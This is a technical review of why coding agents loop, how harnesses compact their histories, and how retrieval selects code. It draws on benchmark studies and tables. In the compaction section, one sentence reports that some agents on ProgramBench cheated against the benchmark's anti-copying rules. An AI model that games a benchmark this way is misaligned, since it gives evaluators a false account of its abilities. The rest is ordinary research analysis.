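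Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, seem at first to contradict this. They studied CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks require a series of tool calls, and counted a loop whenever an agent made the same call twice and got the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, and about twice as often when the harness summarised the history. They then took 300 histories, each ending just before the model's next action, and made one version of each with the model's most recent call and its result, and one without. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included the call and its result, and in 48.8% when it didn't.

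So having the text of a call in the history made repetition more likely in one study and less likely in the other, probably in large part because the calls had different origins. Gumaan wrote the failing calls, which the models would rarely have chosen unprompted, so putting their text in the history gave the models a new option to copy. In DeLoop, the model had chosen the call itself, so removing the record put the model back in nearly the same situation, and it often made the same choice.

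Gumaan's tests of a free-running agent support this explanation. On 24 tasks where a model with 500 million parameters made its own mistakes, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated earlier ones. Deleting each failed call from the history raised that share to 80%, because the agent always chose the most likely token and so made the same call when given the same history. Replacing the failed call with a description lowered the share to 16%, and blocking the exact text lowered it to 8%.

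These loops also occurred in short contexts. CodeGym runs with the full history averaged about 24,000 tokens, a small fraction of leading models' context windows.

### Whether loops cause failure

Runs that contain a loop fail more often. Across the six Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, against 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. But an agent is more likely to loop on a task that it can't solve, so the loops could be a result of the task's difficulty rather than the cause of the failure.

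The researchers ran a better test by training agents to avoid loops. From each looping run, they took the repeated call as a bad example and the first different, useful call that followed as a good one. After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs with summarised histories, down from 57.3%, and needed 4.7 steps per task instead of 15. But its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%.

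Before training, this model failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. If loops had caused that whole difference, removing most of them should have raised the success rate by about nine points. The actual gain was less than one point, so for this model the loops mainly wasted time on tasks it would have failed anyway. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did gain about seven points from the same kind of training. Larger models may make better use of the steps they save, although the training could also have improved them in other ways.

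### Earlier errors lead to more errors

An agent can also get worse without repeating itself exactly, if its earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. The prompt assigns a number to each of many common words. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

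To separate the effect of length from that of content, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, where the history had the same length in every version. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

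Larger models were just as prone to this second effect, but models that reason before answering avoided it. That is encouraging for programming, since leading coding agents generally use such models. The addition task also had no test to reveal a mistake, whereas an agent that runs its code gets a chance to correct itself at each step.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that models that lose track of this running total can still keep a counter when they only have to add one each turn.

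### When three attempts count as one

Repetition matters most when a programmer relies on retries. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time. If three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If the second and third attempts copy the first, the chance stays at 30%.

A low return on retries doesn't prove that a model is copying earlier text. If a model solves the same 30 tasks out of 100 on every run, as model A did with its 80 in the earlier example, fresh attempts solve no additional tasks even when it copies nothing.

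Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, attributes one such result to failed attempts that remain in the context. An agent from the company Verdent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first try and 81.2% within three tries. Independent attempts with the same chance on every problem would have reached 98.6%. Yang's model gives the first attempt a success rate of *p₀* and every later attempt a lower rate, *p₁*, because of the failed work in the context. The chance of success within *K* attempts is then

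*p₀* + (1 − *p₀*)(1 − (1 − *p₁*)^(*K*−1))

With *p₀* at 76.1%, the formula closely matches Verdent's result if *p₁* is 11.3%. The match is weak evidence for the formula, since Yang chose *p₁* to fit that one result.

Differences in problem difficulty explain the numbers equally well. Suppose the agent always solves 69.3% of the problems, has a 50% chance on each of another 13.6%, and never solves the remaining 17.1%. Independent attempts would then give 76.1% on the first try and 81.2% within three. Yang's comparison with another agent, USEagent, shows that difficulty can have a large effect. USEagent started afresh each time and went from 33.2% on one try to 49.5% within five. An equal chance on every problem would have given 86.7% within five, and Yang attributes the shortfall to task difficulty.

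Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry. This may produce a different attempt if the agent chooses its tokens with some randomness, but Gumaan's small agent had no randomness and made the same call again.

Different attempts aren't necessarily better ones. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) examined 38 failed attempts by coding agents and found 37 different patches. Starting with a fresh context changed how the agents failed but didn't raise their success rate. Another agent then received all the failed patches for four tasks and solved none of the tasks, although it passed 99 of the 100 relevant tests on one. The agents hadn't collapsed onto a single answer, but they lacked whatever they needed to get the last details right.

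### Separating length, content and difficulty

Of the three possible causes, repeated content has the strongest evidence. Deleting repeated text ended verbatim loops, and adding the text of a failed call made small models more likely to repeat the call, even when length stayed the same. Difficulty explains much of why retries help so little, and probably many of the loops in failed runs. Length directly affects accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues' error-free histories show, but there is little evidence that it causes repetition by itself or makes a model's answers less varied.

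Length can still contribute indirectly, because a long session has room for more failed edits. Hard bugs also lead to long sessions. Google's Pokémon observation can't be used to separate these factors, because context length, the number of past mistakes and the difficulty of the game could all have increased together.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tested agents that retried real Python bugs after a failed attempt. Some agents were told only that the attempt had failed, while others also received its full transcript or a short lesson drawn from it. Since all the agents knew about the failure, comparing those given the transcript with those given only the notice isolates the effect of the old text. Agents with the transcript did somewhat better, whereas contamination from the old text would have made them do worse, but most of the differences were too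 small to be conclusive. Many attempts also ended because the agent ran out of allowed responses.

To test length as well, a researcher could prepare four histories for each bug:

| | No failed edit | The same failed edit three times |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | A | B |
| 200,000 tokens | C | D |

The bug, the state of the code, the model, the harness, the temperature and the number of remaining steps would be the same in all four histories. Neutral text, such as logs from unrelated tests, would pad each history to the right length. The failed edit should be one the model made itself, because this seems to have mattered a lot in the studies of repeated calls.

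The researcher would then run the agent perhaps 20 times from each history and count how often it repeated the failed edit. An increase from A to B would mean that having the edit in the history caused the repetition, while an increase from A to C would mean that length did. To measure variety, the researcher would group the patches by which tests they pass, so that patches differing only in variable names would not count as different solutions. Success rates for each bug would show whether retries failed because the attempts were too similar or because the bug was too hard for the model.

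## Shortening an agent's history by summary and deletion

When an agent's history is about to fill the context window, the harness can replace it with a shorter version. Developers call this compaction. It can make an agent more reliable by removing text the agent no longer needs, but it can also delete the only record of something important, such as a fix that has already failed.

### What happens as the window fills up

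Harnesses usually start compaction when the context window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The default for Docker's agent is 90%, according to the company's *Managing Context & Compaction*. Coder uses 70% for its agent Mux. Programmers can often change this threshold. In Claude Code, for example, `/autocompact 500k` starts compaction at 500,000 tokens.

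The simplest form of compaction deletes old command output. Salle and colleagues tested one set of rules for this in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The harness keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent output, and replaces older output with a short notice that it has cleared the content. The commands stay, so the history still records that the agent ran the tests, but not the result. The harness deletes output only if this would free at least 20,000 tokens.

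The other common form is a summary written by the model. Claude Code clears old output first and summarises the conversation if it still needs room, according to *Claude Code*, a set of university slides. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which the agent fixes a login bug, reading four source files, editing two and running the tests. Summarising cuts the conversation from about 14,400 tokens to about 1,700. The summary covers the programmer's requests, the files involved and important snippets from them, errors and their fixes, and unfinished work. It leaves out the full command output and the model's intermediate reasoning.

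The next request to the model contains the general instructions, the project notes, the summary and some files. Anthropic says that Claude Code re-reads up to five of the most recently modified files that the agent has read or edited. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, or about 500 lines at ten tokens a line, the model gets only its path and has to open it again. Rules that apply to only part of a project are also missing from the request until the agent next opens a file they apply to.

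OpenAI's version is harder to inspect. Once the history passes a threshold set by the developer, OpenAI replaces it with an encrypted item that carries the important state forward, sometimes keeping parts of the old history too. OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses this service automatically, according to Vercel. Programmers can't read the encrypted item, so they can't check whether it mentions a failed fix.

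### A failed fix that the summary leaves out

Suppose an agent is working on the tax bug from earlier, in a project that stores its rates as percentages. The agent divides the rate by 100 inside `total_price`. Invoices are now correct, but a test for price quotes fails, because `quotes.py` already divides the rate before it calls the function. The agent undoes the edit and reads more files to find a better place for it. Then the window fills up, and the model writes this summary:

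```text
Task: fix the tax on invoices.
Cause: the project stores rates as percentages, but total_price expects a fraction.
State: the code is unchanged.
Next: convert the rate, then run the tests.
```

Every line is accurate, but the obvious way to follow the last one is to divide by 100 in `total_price`. The agent makes the same edit again, and the same test fails. Re-reading the code before the edit wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because undoing the first attempt removed all trace of it from the files. One more line in the summary could have:

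```text
Tried: dividing by 100 in total_price. Broke the quotes test, because quotes.py already divides.
```

Omissions like this may partly explain why Qwen3-8B looped about twice as often with summarised histories in the DeLoop study.

A summary can also contain the right fact but the wrong conclusion. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary from a Django repair that recorded an unresolved syntax error but proposed finishing without further action. The run failed its evaluation with a syntax error.

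### Deleting old output or summarising it

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared deletion with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, using the SWE-agent harness. In preliminary tests, command results and file contents made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step, so deleting them shortens the history a lot while keeping the model's reasoning and actions. One version of the agent kept the results of only the last ten steps. Another summarised 21 steps at a time and kept the last ten in full. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

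| Model | Full history | Old output deleted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

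Summarizing and deleting history each cut the cost roughly in half for most models, and neither method was consistently better at solving problems. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that shortening the history doesn't significantly reduce performance, but in their results Gemini with reasoning lost 4 points with deletion and 9 with summaries, and both losses were statistically significant.

Summaries sometimes made runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 steps with summaries, 44 with deletion and 50 with its full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary may hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost.

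How much output to keep depends on the harness. When the researchers used the ten-step setting in another harness, OpenHands, performance dropped sharply. It matched that of the summary method when they kept the results of 58 steps. They think this is because OpenHands leaves failed retries in the history, so ten steps there contain less useful information.

Lindenbauer and colleagues also combined the methods, deleting old output continually and summarising only after 43 more steps had built up. On 50 problems, this cost 7% less than deletion alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The share of problems solved rose by 2.6 percentage points, or about one problem.

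### When a shorter history helps

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to choose when to compact its history, for example after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts editing, when it no longer needs most of its search results. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified and averaged each result over three runs. With its full history, the untrained model solved 30.4% of the problems. When the harness forced it to compact at 16,000 tokens, regardless of what it was doing, it solved 28.8%. The trained agent solved 39.6% with a 256,000-token window that no run came close to filling.

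Most of that last gain came from the training. When the researchers ran the same trained model but ignored its requests to compact, its score was only 1.9 points lower with a budget of $4 per problem, but 19.9 points lower with a budget of $0.10. For this model, compaction therefore helped mainly by making each step cheaper, so the agent could finish before the money ran out. The small gain at $4 suggests removing old text also improved the agent's work a little.

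Training also improved the summaries. After a first stage of training on corrected examples, 3.1% of summaries left out relevant facts about the task or the code, and 8.2% left out a concrete next step. After a second stage that rewarded only patches that passed the tests, these figures fell to 0.2% and 2.2%. Zhang and colleagues found the omissions mainly by searching for keywords, so they may have overlooked subtler ones, such as the missing line about `quotes.py`.

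Compaction helps more when an agent would otherwise run out of context. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested small models with limited windows on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Among 102 pairs of runs long enough for compaction to matter, the agents solved 42 without it and 54 with it. The estimated gain was 12.3 percentage points, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.6 to 23.0. Runs without compaction could end because the window was full, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that the models worked better with less text in context.

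### What an agent can recover

SWE-bench problems are often too short to test compaction well. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) collected successful SWE-bench runs and removed the shortest, but the rest still averaged only 8,800 tokens. Salle and colleagues used much longer tasks, including rebuilding the code behind research papers (PaperBench) and recreating command-line programs from their behaviour and documentation (ProgramBench).

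Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 38% on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 60% at 260,000 or more. The two OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at 160,000 tokens, compared with two or fewer at 380,000. No setting switched compaction off, so the test can't show whether the newer models would do better without it. It also covered only three papers, with two runs per paper in each setting.

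Salle and colleagues think the newer models coped because most of what they lost was still on disk. An agent can read a source file again, but some information exists only in the history:

| Information in the old history | Where the agent can find it after compaction |
|---|---|
| Source files | On disk |
| Edits it has kept | On disk |
| Test results | By running the tests again |
| An edit it tried and undid | Only in the summary or saved notes |
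| An instruction such as "don't change `quotes.py`" | Only in the summary or saved notes |

Salle and colleagues checked whether 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions were kept in the next summary. Summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets what to leave alone can damage part of the project even if its code passes every test.

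The losses also build up, because each summary is based on the one before. The ProgramBench prompt has three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original program. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules and the tenth about two, even though the harness's instructions were to include constraints. The average GPT-5.3-Codex summary lacked 2.7 of the three rules, compared with 0.5 for Opus 4.6. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

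The choice of summariser mattered for some models. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 59% to 43%, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. GPT-5.4's score fell just as much when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning before summarising. That reasoning may be the only record of why the model abandoned an approach.

An agent has little reason to search a saved copy of its history for a fact it doesn't know is missing. When Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and included its location in the summary so that the agent could look things up, no model did clearly better, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 38% to about 24%.

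### Rewriting the history after every step

Compaction can also cause repetition even when the model keeps all the facts it needs. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks, which involved answering questions from files, databases, documents and the web. The harness had the model rewrite a short working memory after every step instead of waiting for the context window to fill. The results may not apply to coding agents, which compact much less often and do different work.

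Where full prompts exceeded 60,000 tokens per call, compaction halved token use and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 5.0). Loops were more common on longer tasks. With compaction, GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks of eleven or more. On one benchmark, 42% of its runs with compaction reached 100 or more model calls, while none did without it.

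The loops had two causes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mostly kept checking results that were still in their memory. In one run, GPT-5.5 had recorded its answer by the ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model GLM-4.7-Flash more often repeated a step to recover something that a rewrite had dropped. A better summary could prevent the second kind of loop, but it might not prevent the first, where the agent already had the answer.

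Despite the smaller prompts, the average cost per task rose by 20% to 80% because the model had to write a new memory at every step, which increased its output by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5. Coding agents avoid most of this extra cost by compacting their history only occasionally.

### Saved notes and fresh starts

Anything the agent must not forget is safer in a file than in the conversation. After each compaction, Claude Code reloads `CLAUDE.md`, the project's main instructions, and `MEMORY.md`, where the agent keeps notes from earlier sessions. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of `MEMORY.md`, whichever is shorter, so it can miss notes later in a long file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that instead repeats important instructions when they apply.

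The programmer can also discard the history and start again from a written plan. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts with an empty conversation, while saved notes carry over. For the tax bug, the plan should give the cause, the failed edit and why it failed, the next step, and any files the agent mustn't change. Gumaan's tests with a small agent are a reason to describe the failed edit rather than omit it. The programmer can correct the plan before the new session begins, which is impossible with OpenAI's encrypted item. The agent can also update the plan file throughout the project, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary of earlier summaries.

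A fresh start removes more noise than a summary does, but it also loses anything nobody wrote down, and the agent has to spend time rereading files. When Anthropic's engineers used fresh starts to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from rushing, runs became slower and used more tokens. Neither Lindenbauer and colleagues nor Salle and colleagues included fresh starts in their comparisons, so there is less evidence on how fresh starts affect resolve rates.

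## How retrieval selects code for the model

Unlike compaction, which shortens text already in the context window, retrieval selects text from outside the window and adds it. When a project is too large or too expensive to send whole, a search selects the code, and the model works with whatever the search returns.

### One bug report, four searches

Suppose a user of the shop project writes: "Customers say their invoices are far too high. A £100 order came to £2,100." This bug report doesn't mention tax or name a function. A good fix needs three files: `billing.py`, which contains `total_price`; `regions.py`, which stores the tax rates as percentages; and `quotes.py`, which already divides the rate by 100 before calling `total_price`.

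Keyword ranking compares the words in the report with the words in each file. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for every word *t* that they share:

score = Σₜ IDF(*t*) · *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b*·*ℓ*/*m*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the file, *ℓ* is the file's length and *m* is the average length. The constants *k* and *b* limit how much a file gains from repeating a word or from being long. IDF gives rare words more weight. In a project of 200 files, a word that occurs in two files has an IDF of about 4.4, and a word that occurs in 100 has an IDF of about 0.7. BM25 would probably rank a file such as `invoice_email.py` first, because it repeats "customer" and "invoice". It might find `billing.py` through the name `invoice_total`, but `regions.py` shares no words with the report and would score zero. If the user had pasted an error message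 containing `total_price`, BM25 would have found the function easily.

Embedding search, also called semantic or dense search, represents the meaning of each piece of code as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the pieces whose embeddings are most similar to the report's. This could connect "far too high" with `subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)` even though they have no words in common. It would probably return code for refunds and discounts too, since that is also about prices. It could easily miss `regions.py`, because a table of country codes and numbers has little obvious connection to invoices.

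Structural search follows a map of which functions call which and which files import which. Starting from `total_price`, it finds the callers, including `quotes.py`, and from them the file that supplies the rates. However, the bug report doesn't name `total_price`, so another method has to find it first. The map can also miss links that exist only when the program runs, such as a call to a function whose name is read from a settings file.

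An agent can search repeatedly, using what it has just read to choose the next search. It might search for "invoice" with the command-line tool grep, open `billing.py`, notice `tax_rate`, search for that name and find the percentages in `regions.py`. The main risk is that the agent stops too early, because dividing by 100 in `total_price` looks like a complete fix if it hasn't searched for other callers. Each search also adds text to the agent's history.

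Most open-source agents leave searching to the model. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 of them. Eight, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, provide ordinary text-search commands and no map of the code. Only one, Moatless Tools, offers embedding search as a tool the model can call. Aider, which lets the programmer choose the files, gives the model a map built with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A file ranks highly if other important files refer to it, and names mentioned in the conversation get ten times their usual weight. The survey left out Claude Code and other products whose source code isn't public.

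### How the wording of a request changes the result

A small change in a query's wording can reverse which of two search methods works better. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from the Python data library pandas, where the function `reset_index` rejected a kind of input that its documentation allowed. When a language model described the problem using terms from the code, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. The issue's original title contained the words "DOC" and "docs", which led BM25 to rank a documentation file first and the right file eighth, while embedding search ranked the right file first.

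Xue and colleagues scored each search with a measure called nDCG@10. If a request needs only one file and the search ranks that file at position *r* in the first ten, the score is 1/log₂(*r* + 1), so first place scores 1, seventh 0.33 and eighth 0.32. The table shows average scores for 1,265 requests from ten Python projects.

| Requests | Embedding search | BM25 | BM25 with suggested names |
|---|---|---|---|
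| Issue reports, 2013–2023 | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Code changes, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Code changes, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Code changes, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

Embedding search beat plain BM25 in every group, but its lead depended on the setup. On the issue reports, the lead was 0.121 when BM25 scored files in pieces of 1,000 characters and 0.034 when it scored whole files. Counting test files as correct answers raised the lead to 0.165, because embedding search often ranks tests first. Published comparisons that split files for BM25 or count test files as correct will exaggerate the benefit of embeddings.

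For the last column, a language model read each request and suggested function names, file names and error terms that the code might contain. For the invoice bug, it might suggest `tax_rate` and `subtotal`. Adding these names put BM25 ahead in every group, although only the lead on issue reports was statistically clear. The projects are well known, so the model may have memorized some of the names in training, and the method may work less well on private code. Still, the result suggests that agents can do well with grep because a capable model can guess a function's likely name and search for it.

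Xue and colleagues could not find a way to predict which method would do better on a given request. Always combining the two rankings worked better than embedding search alone, including on 539 requests that they had set aside for a final test. A common way to combine rankings gives each file the score

Σ 1/(60 + rank)

with one term for each method. In the pandas example with the original title, the right file ranks eighth and first, so it scores 1/68 + 1/61, or 0.031. If embedding search had put the documentation file in 40th place, that file would score 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026, and drop below the right one.

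The best method also depends on the type of task. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tested searches on 345 requests from 25 projects. The tasks included finding the tests for a change, the extra files needed to answer a review comment, the cause of a failing test, and the other files that an edit affects. Embedding models found the largest share of the needed files on three of these tasks, though the best model varied by task. A structural map modelled on Aider's did best on failing tests, with 83.7% of the needed files in its first 20 results, compared with 79.7% for the embedding model that did best overall. This is probably because an error trace names functions and files, which gives a structural search a starting point. Combining the two rankings raised the figure to 88.0%.

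A ranking always has a file at the top, even if the project contains nothing relevant. Qin and Xie included 50 issues with causes outside the project's code, such as a third-party library or a user's mistake. Rejecting results with low confidence scores did not help with these issues. An agent that acts on the top result could therefore edit correct code to fix a problem that originated outside the project.

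### Precision and recall of the selected code

Two numbers describe the quality of a selection. Recall is the share of the needed code that the search found, and precision is the share of the selected code that the task needs. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the invoice bug, which needs three files, two searches might compare like this:

| | Files selected | Needed files among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
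|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow search | 4 | 2 (`billing.py`, `quotes.py`) | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| Broad search | 12 | 3 | 25% | 100% | 40% |

The narrow search has the higher F1, but it misses `regions.py`, so the model has to guess how the project stores tax rates. A capable model might do better with the broad selection. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but in programming one missing file can make a correct fix impossible.

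Extra files can still lower the resolve rate. They dilute the model's attention, and some may closely resemble the relevant code, such as an old module with its own `total_price`. They also give the model more places to make a wrong edit, as in the SymPy repair where GPT-5-mini changed `polytools.py` instead of adding a guard to `Mod.eval`.

When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in 2023, their baseline ranked files with BM25 and added them to the prompt up to a set length. Longer prompts contained more of the needed files, but the models solved fewer problems with them. The models solved very few problems at any length, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

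*MRCoder* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) found a similar pattern in small code models and tested a remedy. The models wrote 230 Python functions from the CoderEval benchmark, with up to ten retrieved blocks of code, each a function or a class. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

| Blocks retrieved | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Same, with MRCoder | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Same, with MRCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
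| 0 | 24.4 | – | 25.2 | – |
| 3 | 31.7 | 37.8 | 31.3 | 31.7 |
| 5 | 37.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.2 |
| 7 | 35.2 | 39.6 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 38.7 | 23.9 | 36.5 |

DeepSeek-Coder solved 55 problems with ten unfiltered blocks, three fewer than with no retrieved code and 17 fewer than with three blocks. The difference of three could be chance, but the difference of 17 is less likely to be. Ten blocks came to only about 7,300 tokens, so the size of the context window did not cause the drop. But on the larger DevEval benchmark, neither model declined much as blocks were added, so extra code doesn't always reduce performance, even for small models.

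MRCoder splits the retrieved blocks into groups of four and has an even smaller model write a rough draft of the function from each group. If a draft calls `load_rate`, MRCoder keeps the blocks that define or use `load_rate`. It also keeps the block most similar to each draft and discards the rest. The main model then writes the function from what is left. With ten blocks, this halved the amount of retrieved code and raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from 23.9% to 36.5%, its best result on CoderEval. A broad search followed by a strict filter can keep recall high while giving the model less irrelevant code.

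Larger models seem to have less need for short contexts. In a study by Sepidband and colleagues, GPT-5-mini fixed more bugs when it was given extra well-chosen files, which contained several times as much code as MRCoder's models received in total.

### Code that agents read but don't use

Resolve rates don't show whether an agent failed to find the right code or found it and then made a mistake. To distinguish these cases, *ContextBench* (February 2026) compared the code that agents read with the code that each fix needs. Experienced developers marked the necessary lines for 1,136 issues in 66 projects, starting from the real fix and tracing the code it depends on. They checked most selections by giving GPT-5 only those lines and testing whether it could solve the issue in several attempts. Five agents, all using GPT-5, worked on a subset of 500 issues.

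| Agent | Main way of searching | File recall | File precision | Line precision | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands | 68.2 | 70.9 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
| Agentless | Fixed stages with embedding search | 60.9 | 35.2 | 31.8 | 45.2 |
| SWE-agent | Special file tools | 72.6 | 53.7 | 22.8 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands | Special file tools | 73.3 | 40.0 | 20.3 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus | Graph of code structure | 71.7 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 51.2 |

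Simple shell search, used by mini-SWE-agent, was by far the most precise at choosing files and missed only slightly more relevant files than most of the complex systems did. The paper concludes that current agents may be over-engineered. But Prometheus, which had the lowest file precision, resolved 20 more issues than mini-SWE-agent. That gap, out of 500 issues, could be partly chance, and the agents also differ in how they edit and test code. The results support the narrower conclusion that elaborate search tools don't select files more precisely.

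The models also differed when they all used mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 53.0% of issues and GPT-5 resolved 47.2%. Both found about 60% of the needed lines, but only 37% of the lines Claude selected and 30% of those GPT-5 selected were needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more precise, with 53% of its selected lines needed, but it found only 31% of the needed lines and resolved 36.4% of issues. Its results don't fit the paper's claim that all the models favour recall over precision. Models that found more of the needed lines tended to resolve more issues, though this may be because stronger models are better at both searching and repair. GPT-5 was an exception, as it found slightly more of the needed lines than Claude but resolved fewer issues.

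All the models lost relevant code between reading it and writing a patch. *ContextBench* had each agent list the code it considered essential before submitting its patch, and compared the list with everything the agent had read. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was about 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.43 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Devstral 2. For the invoice bug, an agent might open `quotes.py`, leave it off the list and write a patch that breaks price quotes. The measure may overstate the loss, because an agent can use a file without listing it.

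On 287 of Qin and Xie's requests, Codex with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 opened none of the needed files in 27% to 29% of cases, and a simpler agent with GPT-5.4 mini opened none in 35%. When the agents did open a needed file, they typically reached the first one by their second or third step. Some of the misses may be less serious than they look, because files outside the official list of needed files can also be useful.

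In the same benchmark, the needed files had a median length of 515 lines, and the relevant passage typically made up 4.7% of its file. An agent that opened only the needed files could therefore still fill its context window mostly with irrelevant lines, unless it read only the relevant part of each one.

### Semantic search against search by sub-agents

Some agents delegate searching to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context window. The sub-agent reads the search results and files, then returns a short report, so the raw text never enters the main agent's window. This should reduce the loss of reliability that comes with longer contexts, but the main agent depends on a summary of code it hasn't read.

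*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, August 2026) compared a sub-agent system with a single agent that could use embedding search and read files. Both systems answered 720 questions about 15 Python projects with each of four models. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, and its verdicts matched the majority view of three software engineers on 84% of a sample. Across the four models, the single agent answered 65.2% of questions correctly and the sub-agent system 46.2%, though the gap varied greatly between models.

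| Model | Semantic search | Search by sub-agents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | 49.6 |

Without Gemini 3 Flash, the averages would be 57.1% with semantic search and 48.4% with sub-agents, so that model accounts for more than half of the overall gap. It had the best score with semantic search and the worst with sub-agents, which suggests that it worked badly with this harness. However, all four models scored higher with semantic search.

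The hand-off between the two agents caused 41.8% of the sub-agent system's failures. In the invoice example, a sub-agent might correctly report that `total_price` adds tax to the subtotal but leave out that the rates are percentages. The main agent would then answer confidently from an incomplete report. In 91% of the hand-off failures, the system gave an answer without any sign that something had gone wrong.

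Hand-offs don't explain the whole gap. Even if all 414 of these failures had become correct answers, the sub-agent system would have reached only about 60.6%, although faulty hand-offs may also have spoiled some answers graded as partly correct. The two systems also had different search tools. The study didn't include a single agent using grep, which would have shown how much of the loss came from delegation and how much from the lack of embeddings.

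The tasks suited semantic search in several ways. The agents answered questions without changing any code, so the index of embeddings could not become outdated. Each question started a new conversation, which left little chance to benefit from keeping the main window clean over a long session. Semantic search's lead also tended to shrink as projects grew, though it was still 13.7 points on a 100-point quality score for the largest project, which had about 861,000 lines. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They used the default sub-agent setup from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, so the results may not apply to sub-agents in Claude Code or Codex.

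Makers of coding tools report more favourable results for sub-agents. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, by Cognition's Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), describes two models trained to run many searches in parallel, whereas the sub-agent in Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' system was the same general model as the main agent. Cognition had noticed that its agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn looking for context. It says the new models find code as well as leading coding models in about a tenth of the time. However, Cognition sells the product, and matching other models at finding code doesn't prove that the main agent makes good use of what the sub-agent reports.

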